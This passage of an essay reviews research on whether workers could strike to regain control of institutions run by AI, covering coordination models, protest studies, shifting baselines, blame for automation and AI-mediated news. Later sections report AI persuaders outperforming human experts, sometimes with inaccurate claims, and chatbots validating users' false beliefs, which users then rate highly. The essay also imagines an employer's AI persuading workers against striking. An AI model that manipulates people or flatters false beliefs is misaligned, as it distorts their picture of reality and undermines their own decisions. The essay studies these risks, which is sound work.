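A frightened elite can raise wages or hand out money, but it has no reason to continue once the danger has passed, and the majority knows this. If the majority can threaten the elite often, it may accept the money, since it will soon be able to demand more. If such chances are rare, the elite has to offer something harder to take back, such as the vote. A majority that can seldom threaten the elite can therefore win more than one that nearly always can. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that this could help explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became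 democratic, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model mostly assumes coordination, because the majority revolts whenever it would gain by revolting. Threshold models explain how people come to act together, and they give another reason why credible threats are rare, because the same grievances can produce a general strike in one month and a lone striker in another. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that workers who get a chance to strike but expect to lose their leverage should hold out for a lasting right, such as a legal power to overrule the AI-run institution's systems. A pay rise would be safe only while the workers could strike again, and robots may end their ability to do so. Even a legal right might not last, because in fuller versions of the model elites can overthrow democracy in a coup, and a coup is more tempting when they have little to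 fear from the majority.

The evidence for the model is difficult to interpret. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the threat is what matters, and nobody can measure it directly. Protests can be used as a proxy, but something else might cause both protest and reform, and many large demonstrations have brought no obvious reform.

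Rulers can also manipulate people's beliefs about whether collective action would succeed. In Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), citizens can overthrow a regime if enough of them rise up, but they are unsure how strong it is. Each receives an imperfect signal of its strength, which the regime can spend resources to inflate. Citizens know the signals may be inflated, but not by how much.

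Unexpectedly, the regime becomes harder to overthrow if people have the same number of sources but each becomes precise enough. People rely more heavily on information that is usually accurate, so a given distortion changes their beliefs more. Having more sources makes the regime easier to overthrow because it has to distort all of them, unless controlling many sources is little harder than controlling a few. In the 60% example, this kind of manipulation would lower p without changing the gains and losses. If manipulated information convinces a worker that the plant could run without her crew, she will stay at work even if it couldn't.

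In Edmond's account, rulers know their own strength and mislead everyone else about it. Knowing more about the public can also protect rulers. *Unsurprising Protests?* (Johansen, 2025), a preprint on autocracies, argues that seemingly democratic institutions let a regime learn how large its opposition is and what it wants, so the regime can withstand larger protests without conceding. On this account, part of a protest's force comes from surprise, so a strike would have less force against an institution that had predicted the turnout.

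### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Most of the models above assume that people are more willing to act when they expect more people to join them, which game theorists call strategic complementarity. Free-riding can produce the reverse, strategic substitutability, in which people stay away because they expect others to act for them. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested which of the two applied to the march for democracy that Hong Kong then held each year on 1 July.

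A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed planned to go, with a small bonus for close guesses. The true figure was 17%. The average guess was almost right, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure, then asked every student how many of those surveyed they thought would actually attend. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong and completed all three surveys.

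The same figure was good news for some students and bad news for others, so the researchers looked at the two groups separately:

| Students' first guess | Change in expected turnout after learning the figure | Marched, not told | Marched, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (873 students) | up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Too high (361 students) | down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students who learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely. This is the opposite of what the benchmark models predict. Combining the two groups, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point.

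The percentages rest on very few people, as only 37 students (3%) marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who were told the true figure marched, compared with one of the 113 who were not told. Among those who had guessed too low, eight of the 585 who were told marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who were not, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The researchers repeated the analysis with 10,000 random reassignments of who had been told and found similar levels of significance. Attendance was self-reported, but a separate test suggested that students answered honestly about peaceful opposition. If students had been trying to please the researchers, those who learned that marching was more popular than they had guessed should also have been more likely to say they had gone, but they were less likely to.

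Cantoni and colleagues offer three tentative explanations. A march may need only a certain number of people to show that the movement is alive, so others can stay at home once that number seems assured. Students also believed that a larger march would make the government more likely to give way, but also more likely to crack down. Finally, attending a small march is a stronger signal of a person's convictions. Those who went after learning that turnout would be lower than they thought had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did.

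For the threshold account, this means that willingness to act need not keep rising as more people join. Granovetter wrote that some cautious people might join a riot at 50% and leave when it passed 90%, for fear of reprisals. With such people in the crowd, participation can swing back and forth instead of settling. The 60% example gives a different reason why willingness might stop rising. Growing confidence in a strike draws people in when strikers gain more from its success than non-strikers do. When non-strikers gain more, the only selfish reason to join is the chance that one's own participation will decide the outcome, and that chance shrinks once the strike seems sure to have more than enough people.

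Workers at an AI-run institution would probably not behave like the Hong Kong students in most strikes. A worker who crosses a picket line is seen by colleagues, whereas a student who skipped a march was one absentee among millions. An employer can also dismiss ten strikers more easily than half of a workforce that it cannot replace, so the danger to each striker usually falls as the strike grows. Cantoni and colleagues expect that in one-off uprisings, and in countries where all protest is illegal, people are more likely to join when they think others will. They also say that the effect they found might reverse at a different level of turnout, and they cite a study of Chilean student protests in which people were more likely to take part if their peers did. Even in Hong Kong, the expectation of a crowd evidently did not stop many people from marching in June 2019, when organisers claimed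 a turnout of almost two million.

The finding applies best where workers have the most leverage. If a fifth of the technicians could stop a plant by striking, each might reasonably assume that enough others would strike anyway. An organiser who announced overwhelming support could therefore lose strikers she would have kept by telling each shift that it was needed.

### Movements led by industrial workers

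The experiment concerns one person's choice about one afternoon, whereas *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) covers movements in which large numbers of people had already chosen to act. It records which social group dominated each major movement against a regime worldwide between 1900 and 2006, and compares how often democracy followed. The groups included industrial workers, the urban middle classes, rural labourers, and ethnic and religious groups.

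Countries with mass movements dominated by industrial workers made more democratic progress than countries with other mass movements or none, and this result remained very robust in tests that accounted for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant-led movements rarely brought democratic reform. The link between urban movements and democracy was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades.

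*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019), a summary for general readers, attributes the workers' success partly to the unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties through which they could coordinate. It contrasts Tunisia's Arab Spring uprising, which drew on a broad coalition that included organised labour and was followed by a democratic transition, with Egypt's, which drew mainly on urban professionals and was followed by a return to autocracy.

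This is the most encouraging evidence that people who do indispensable work can win a say in how others govern them, since these movements won political gains and not just better pay. It also fits the threshold account. A union lowers many thresholds at once, because members know that others have promised to act, expect some support if they lose their jobs, and can see how many will join before anyone takes a risk. But industrial workers had both structural and associational power, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Lacking either kind of power may explain why peasants failed, and Dahlum and colleagues add that peasants may also have wanted democracy less.

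The comparison is also observational. Industrial workers are numerous in industrial countries, which may become democratic for other reasons. The researchers controlled for several of these, and *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version covering 1900 to 2012, reports tests for whether opposition arises where democracy is already on its way. These tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. The data also miss the start of coordination, because they include only movements that had already grown large enough for historians to notice. They leave out factories where most people would have walked out if somebody else had gone first.

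## Noticing a gradual loss of control and naming its cause

Movements led by industrial workers had a known opponent from the start, usually a government. Workers in an AI-run institution may have no such opponent, and perhaps no specific date when they lost control. They would have to notice that people no longer control the institution before they could decide to strike over it, and then work out who could restore that control.

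### Why a slow loss may set off no response

People judge a change by comparing the present with an earlier state they remember, which is often recent. In a 1995 article, the marine biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its own careers as normal, so every generation measured decline from a lower starting point. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Similarly, someone who joins a warehouse where software already dismisses people may think that this is how warehouses work. Colleagues who remember a human manager could tell the newcomer otherwise, but they leave over time.

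Control may also be lost without any event for people to react to. A hospital group might let an AI system draft the staff rota one year, approve overtime the next and choose which wards to close a few years later. Managers might keep signing each decision long after they had stopped changing any. Their signatures could be a formality for years before anyone found out, because the only way to find out is for a manager to refuse to sign.

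The usual signs of trouble might be missing. When Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment in government, they imagine less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. They also point out that it is hard to measure how well an economy or a state serves people, because there is often no outside reference point. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money the systems spend without supervision. Without such figures, a worker would have to rely on her own impressions and whatever her employer publishes.

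A sceptic could reply that societies respond forcefully once a threat does visible damage. Governments paid little attention to airport security before 11 September 2001, then transformed it within months. This is a good reason to expect a reaction if an AI-run institution causes a disaster, but a weaker one if the loss of control does no damage until late, when workers may have little leverage left.

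### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Climate researchers have measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather changes. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same county and week. People posted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when those temperatures recurred over several years. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the reference stopped attracting extra comment once a county had had such weather for more than five years in a row. People's baseline for normal weather came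 from the previous two to eight years, with the most recent years counting most.

People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that still bothered them. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that did not mention weather, and extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years. They then applied the moving baseline to projections for a century of high emissions. Each year came out only slightly warmer than people would expect, and about a quarter of years came out cooler.

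The same arithmetic applies to any steady change. If something grows by g each year, and people compare it with an average of past years whose mean age is L, the gap they see is

g × L

however far it has moved in total. Suppose that AI systems take over another 3% of an institution's decisions every year, and that staff compare today with the average of two to eight years ago. If they weight those years equally, L is 5, so the gap they see is 15 percentage points. It is 15 points when AI makes 30% of the decisions and still 15 points when AI makes 90%.

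A loss of control over an institution is harder to notice than a change in the weather, because people can't feel who made a decision and may suffer no discomfort while their pay is rising. Weather stations also have records going back decades, whereas few employers record how often a person overruled the software. But AI may change institutions much faster than emissions change the climate. If a company handed most of its decisions to AI within two years, its staff would still be comparing it with a company that people ran, and they would see nearly the whole change. The baseline effect is therefore a danger mainly if the loss takes a decade or more.

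People's posts are also a poor guide to their beliefs. Moore and colleagues say that remarkable weather and belief in climate change are not connected in a straightforward way, and they expect storms, floods and wildfires to be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Many people accept what scientists tell them about climate change, regardless of what they remember about past winters. Similarly, workers could learn from a union or an inspector that nobody supervises the system that runs their plant.

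How they learned it might make a difference. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (final version 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed online participants 80 years of winters in a fictional town. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature, and others saw a graph of whether the local lake had frozen each year. The two trends were equally strong. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale of 1 to 10. Those who saw the temperatures gave an average rating of 6.6, and those who saw the lake gave 7.5. Records from five real lakes produced a similar difference.

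In another experiment, neither graph contained a sudden change, but 73% of people who saw the lake graph thought it did, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model for detecting sudden changes made the same mistake. A slow drift in temperature can look like ordinary variation between years, but a run of winters without ice looks like a new situation.

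The share of decisions that AI makes changes gradually, like the temperature in Liu's study, while whether anyone in the building can cancel a dismissal has a yes-or-no answer, like whether the lake froze. A union that asked management this yes-or-no question every year might alarm its members more than one that published percentages. The answers would also mislead members less than the lake graph misled Liu's participants, because the power to overrule a system can disappear on a particular day, with a new contract or a software update. But the participants spent about two minutes on a finished graph, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people normally experience such a change gradually. They also did not test whether people who found the lake graph more alarming then acted on it.

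### Ten losses, none of them worth a strike

Even workers who notice every loss may never reach a point where a strike over what they have lost is worthwhile. Suppose a workforce acts as one, with no free-riding or doubts about colleagues. An AI-run institution takes control away from it in ten steps, each of which does the workforce 3 units of harm. A strike does it 10 units of harm whether or not it succeeds. The chance of winning is 80% at step one and falls by 8 percentage points with each further step, perhaps because robots are taking over more of the work.

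At step n the workforce has lost 3n, and its chance of winning is 0.88 − 0.08n. A strike to recover its losses is therefore worth

(0.88 − 0.08n) × 3n

which is never more than 7.2. Early on, there is too little to recover, and later there is too little chance of recovering it. A strike that costs 10 never pays.

A strike at step one to prevent all ten losses is worth 80% of 30, or 24. The table also includes a strike that would recover past losses and prevent later ones.

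| Step | Chance of winning | Recover losses so far | Prevent this loss and later ones | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 72% | 4.3 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 64% | 5.8 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 56% | 6.7 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 48% | 7.2 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 40% | 7.2 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 32% | 6.7 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 8% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

A preventive strike is worthwhile until step four, and a strike that does both is worthwhile until step six. After that, no strike is worthwhile, although the workforce still has a 32% chance of winning at step seven.

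The figure of 24 assumes that the workforce knows nine more steps are coming. Let q be the probability it gives to that, with the alternative being that the first step is the only one. A preventive strike at step one is then worth 0.8 × (3 + 27q), which is more than 10 only if q is above about 35%. By step four, the workforce has better evidence of a pattern, but the same kind of strike is worthwhile only if the workforce is more than about 83% sure that the remaining steps will follow. Whether it strikes in time depends on whether its confidence rises faster than this threshold.

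Noticing the present loss is therefore not enough to justify a strike. At step one, a worker who says "it's only a rota system" is right about the rota system. To win her support, her colleagues would have to persuade her that nine more things will happen, and they might be wrong.

In some ways, the example makes resistance look harder than it might be. If the strike had cost 7 instead of 10, recovering losses would have been barely worthwhile at steps five and six. Workers can also make a credible threat, which costs less than a strike, or add a demand about control to a pay dispute they would have had anyway. In other ways, the example makes resistance look easier, because it assumes that a victory is permanent and that workers know their chances of winning.

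### General worry and knowledge of a specific loss

Many people already say they fear losing control to AI. The polling firm Public First surveyed people in countries ranging from Canada and Japan to Nigeria and Vietnam, and loss of human control over advanced AI, job losses and misuse were among the most common concerns, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many respondents said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about how AI and automation would affect work, but little factual knowledge of these technologies.

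In an American poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the past year. Nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI.

Physical workers seem less likely to think that AI affects their own work. Akana (2026), in *It's You, Not Me*, reports a Philadelphia Fed survey that measured whether people agreed that AI was affecting their own job or career. A negative score means people tended to disagree. Construction had the lowest score of any industry, at −41.3, and retail scored −30.2. Information, professional and business services scored +7.0, and executives scored +5.1. Less educated and lower-paid people also disagreed more.

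Construction workers may well be right that their jobs are safe from AI, especially during a boom in data-centre building. But a crane operator could be right that no machine will replace her and still work for a port run entirely by AI. Any plan that relies on physical workers' leverage would have a problem if the workers who keep that leverage longest were also the least likely to think AI affects them.

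Pay divides people differently when pollsters ask about being replaced. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce in June 2026 for Groundwork Collaborative (2026), a campaign group. Among those earning less than $50,000, 10% expected AI to replace their jobs, compared with 5% of high earners. Low-paid workers include cashiers and call-centre staff as well as cleaners and packers, so these figures are weak evidence about manual workers. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. According to the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share of workers worried about this grew during 2025, but workers expected AI to restructure many jobs more than they expected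 it to eliminate human labour on a large scale.

None of these surveys asked manual workers whether they expect people to lose control of the institutions that employ them, and no poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

Even if manual workers shared the general fear that AI will take control, it might not help them much, because they wouldn't necessarily know what had changed at their own workplaces. A worker may know that since March nobody at the depot can alter the roster, but think of it as a nuisance and never connect it with AI taking control. Workers would strike over control only if they made that connection.

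Losing a job is much more obvious than losing a say in how institutions are run, yet people who lose their jobs are sometimes unsure whether AI played a part. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) describes a survey of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year. Of these, 73% said AI had nothing to do with it, 13% said AI had replaced their role or reduced the need for it, and 14% did not know. The sample is small, and nobody checked the answers against employers' records. The 73% may be right, since firms cut jobs for many reasons.

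### From grievance to demand

In *Rethinking Industrial Relations* (1998), the British industrial relations scholar John Kelly observed that workers are often dissatisfied but seldom strike. His mobilisation theory holds that workers act only when they feel a sense of injustice, meaning they believe someone has broken a rule or violated a right. They must also blame an employer or a government for it, rather than bad luck, the market or their own shortcomings. They need to see themselves as a group whose interests conflict with the employer's, and to believe that acting together could succeed. Kelly gave leaders and activists a large part in this process because they persuade colleagues that a problem is unfair and that somebody is responsible.

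For example, a driver whose shifts keep changing may think that she is bad at planning her life or that delivery work is just like this. A union representative might tell her that the company set the scheduling system to cut overtime, that it broke an agreement on notice periods, and that forty other drivers have the same problem. Her shifts are still as irregular as before, but she now has a grievance she can take to someone.

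Maurizio Atzeni, who studied car workers in Argentina, disputed that a sense of injustice has to come first. He argued that the idea is too individual to explain collective action, and that solidarity grows out of working together and can appear suddenly when people start to act. If he is right, workers could begin a strike without a clear idea of who was to blame and develop one during the dispute, though they would still need somebody to settle with.

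If competition between firms drives gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, its true cause is the impersonal kind that Kelly expected to discourage action. Organisers may get more people to strike by blaming one greedy chief executive. But if the strike forces her to put people back in charge and her competitors don't do the same, her company may lose business until it has to hand control back to AI.

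### Blaming trade and immigration

Workers can also act on a real injury but blame the wrong cause. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu argued that Americans whose jobs are vulnerable to automation tend to turn against immigrants and foreign workers. She matched about 2,650 respondents to a national survey from the 2016 election with estimates of how easily computers could take over their occupations. People in more vulnerable occupations were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and immigration, even after she accounted for education, income, party, nationalism and the level of imports in their industry. The pattern also held among workers such as waiters and firefighters, whose jobs imports hardly affect. Of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem, three mentioned automation or technology.

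Wu gives several reasons why people might blame trade and immigration rather than automation. Politicians can stir up feeling against a group of people more easily than against machines, and a tariff or a border wall looks like a simple remedy. People also like what technology does for them. Everyone in town can see a factory move abroad, but automation happens indoors. But her evidence for misplaced blame is indirect, because the survey did not ask people what they thought had caused their own difficulties. Trade and immigration also dominated the 2016 campaign, so the same people might have blamed something else in another year.

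In 2019, Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether telling people about automation changes their minds. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that learning about the threat corrected people's views of it, but did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports the same result in all three experiments. A short text is a weak treatment compared with years of campaign speeches, so Zhang's result does not show that a sustained effort by a union would fail. The information may matter more to people who have already been hurt. In another American survey experiment, people who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them were more likely than others to support nationalist policies, but this difference disappeared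 once they knew the cause of the shock.

Other research suggests that workers who fear automation do sometimes direct their response at automation itself. Kuo et al. (2021) found that workers worried about displacement wanted policies to slow technological change. An experiment described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) found that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. That is encouraging for associational power, although workers who plan to join a union may not do so.

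Generative AI may have made the cause easier to name. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that many believed AI harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. These people preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* adds that such policies might include heavy regulation or bans. Opinion on AI already divides along party lines, which could split a workforce before anyone proposes a strike. Using generative AI may also weaken opposition to it. In the experiment *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who had used it felt no more at risk and became less willing to limit its use.

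Surveys that ask about AI also make it easy to blame AI, so they cannot show how often people would bring it up unprompted. Wu's respondents had to think of automation for themselves, and almost none did. A repeat of her question would probably get more than three mentions now, because AI is in the news far more than automation was in 2016.

The harm from misplaced blame depends on what workers want. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) observe that a better social safety net could help manufacturing workers whether trade or automation threatens their jobs, so people who blame the wrong one can still end up with a useful policy. But a policy aimed at the wrong cause would not give workers back control. If dockworkers had lost their say to a scheduling system, blamed foreign crews and won a limit on hiring them, the system would still set everyone's hours.

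### Weaker outrage at algorithms

Workers who correctly identify an AI system as the cause may be less angry than they would be at a person. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023), using cases in which a company's hiring disadvantaged women. In some versions an employee made the decisions, and in others an algorithm did. People were less outraged when it was the algorithm, and they were also less likely to hold the company responsible or think it legally liable. The main reason was that they did not believe an algorithm could be prejudiced. (Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.)

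This matters for Kelly's theory because a sense of injustice often involves motive. A supervisor who gives the worst shifts to the people who complained last month is taking revenge, but a system that gives them the same shifts because it predicts they will probably resign anyway has no such motive, although the effect on them is identical. Bigman and colleagues studied discrimination in hiring, mostly with people who read about it rather than experienced it, so the reduction in anger might be smaller among workers who get the bad shifts themselves.

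Workers may direct some of their anger at whoever is nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system the operator barely controlled. In an AI-run depot, drivers would probably blame the shift supervisor. They might force her out and get a new supervisor with no more authority than she had.

People can nevertheless become angry about an algorithm. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced English schools to cancel exams, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and lowered nearly 40% of them. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and within four days the government abandoned the model's grades. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed "a mutant algorithm", but the protesters had held ministers responsible. Each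 of them had also suffered a specific loss on a known date, and could easily compare the grade they received with the one their teacher had proposed. People who lose control gradually have no such specific loss, date or easy comparison to point to.

Organisers might do better to object to software making the decisions than to the results. In earlier experiments, Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turn out well. Organisers can complain that no person decided who would lose their job without having to show that the software had a motive, or even that it chose badly.

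### Whom to ask when no manager decides

To settle a dispute, workers need to find someone who can change the decision, and they can leave aside the difficult question of who made it. In an AI-run institution, the owners or the board can usually change it as long as they have the legal power to replace the system or limit what it does. That power is less useful if the managers who could run the place without the system left years ago.

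The AI company that supplies the system may have more practical influence, because it could change how the system behaves at hundreds of workplaces at once. But it does not employ the workers, and the law often makes it hard for them to strike against anyone except their own employer. British law does not protect sympathy strikes, and American law restricts boycotts of companies outside the dispute. A government is the most suitable target for a demand about control, because it could bind every competitor and so remove the pressure that makes any one firm give way. It is also a difficult target, because British legal protection for disputes with an employer does not cover strikes over government policy.

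Workers may not notice a loss of human control during an ordinary dispute. A company could authorise its AI system to negotiate over pay, and the system might agree to a fair rise within minutes, more readily than a manager would have. The workers would find out whether any person could still agree to limit the system's decisions only if they asked for such a limit.

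## How AI-mediated information affects what workers know about one another

Workers who have noticed a loss of control and found someone to make demands of still need to expect enough colleagues to join them. They form that expectation from news, conversations and messages, which AI systems increasingly select, summarise or write. This can change what a worker knows about her own workplace and about strikes elsewhere, and it can persuade her that a strike is right or pointless. It also affects whether she knows that her colleagues have heard the same things. Workers can be well informed and agree with one another, yet stay at work because each is unsure what the others know.

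### Learning about a strike from a chatbot

Few people get most of their news from AI, but its use is growing. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations notes that the survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, Ponsford (2026) reports that 21% of British adults told the regulator Ofcom they had used AI for news in the past month, including 37% of those aged 25 to 34.

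According to the Reuters Institute, chatbot use is highest among the most intensive news consumers, at 18%, compared with 7% among people who get news once a day. If the workers who start strikes also follow the news closely, what chatbots tell them could matter more than one would expect from the overall rate of use.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published one of the largest tests of AI assistants' accuracy, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major errors of fact. Assistants were improving, though. In the BBC's results alone,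 the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC test. The October 2025 figures may therefore overstate how often current assistants make errors, but the EBU was still citing them in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

More recent tests used other methods and had mixed results. The start-up Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, but it used its own AI model to judge the answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia about three-quarters of the time and did better than search engines. The comparison with search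 engines is useful because a worker who didn't ask a chatbot would probably use one or believe a rumour.

The facts workers need for a strike are unusually hard for a chatbot to get right. The Straits Times notes that chatbots often struggle with breaking stories about which there is little information online, and a walkout by the crew across town this morning would be such a story. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity's staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Northern Ireland has its own strike law, so a worker in Belfast who asked how to call a legal strike might get the rules for England.

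### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, typically chatted by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human.

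The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most had time to prepare, and the best could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The first column of figures shows how far each group moved people's opinions, and the second shows how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
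|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

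The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

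Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

This matters less for a strike than it seems to, because an employer who wants to defeat a ballot on Thursday needs workers to have doubts only until then. The follow-up doesn't show, however, how much of the effect remains after the first few days. Persuading people over many years that an AI-run institution is in good hands would take repeated conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

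An employer's AI would also face harder conditions than the AI in the study. The human persuaders in the study were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. A shop steward who has worked beside a technician for ten years is such a person. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and workers know a lot about their own plant. Finally, the decision in the study, whether to give away part of a pound, was much smaller than the decision to risk a job.

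A union could use the same technology, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small groups compete with rich ones. They point out that if both sides have the technology, power may go to the companies that supply it, because those companies can decide which positions people can use their models to argue for.

### How users rate conversations that mislead them

A chatbot can also mislead a worker without being told to persuade her, by agreeing with what she already suspects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not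 really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

A transcript seldom shows what a user values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had such potential if the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, or if the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a loose standard for a four-level scale.

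Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common severe type. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations.

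To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of over 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who regretted acting on the AI's advice gave lower ratings, but users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ones, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

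Sharma and colleagues found that when the AI distorted reality, it usually did so by validating what users already believed, most often about what other people think or intend. A worker considering a strike needs to know what her coworkers think and intend. If she suspects that the night shift would let her down, a chatbot that agrees could strengthen her suspicion, and she would probably be satisfied with the answer. But the study did not examine conversations about strikes separately. It also covered only one company's chatbot, used that company's own models as raters, and looked at each conversation in isolation, so it could not follow what most users did next.

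### Everyone informed, nobody sure

Even perfectly accurate assistants might not help workers act together. Suppose that a strike needs 60% of the workforce, that 70% would join if they expected it to succeed, and that each worker's assistant privately tells her about the 70%. She still has to guess how many colleagues have heard it. If she thinks that half of them have, and that the rest will stay at work, she expects a turnout of at most 35% and stays at work herself. For her to expect 60%, the share who have heard, s, must satisfy

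0.7 × s ≥ 0.6

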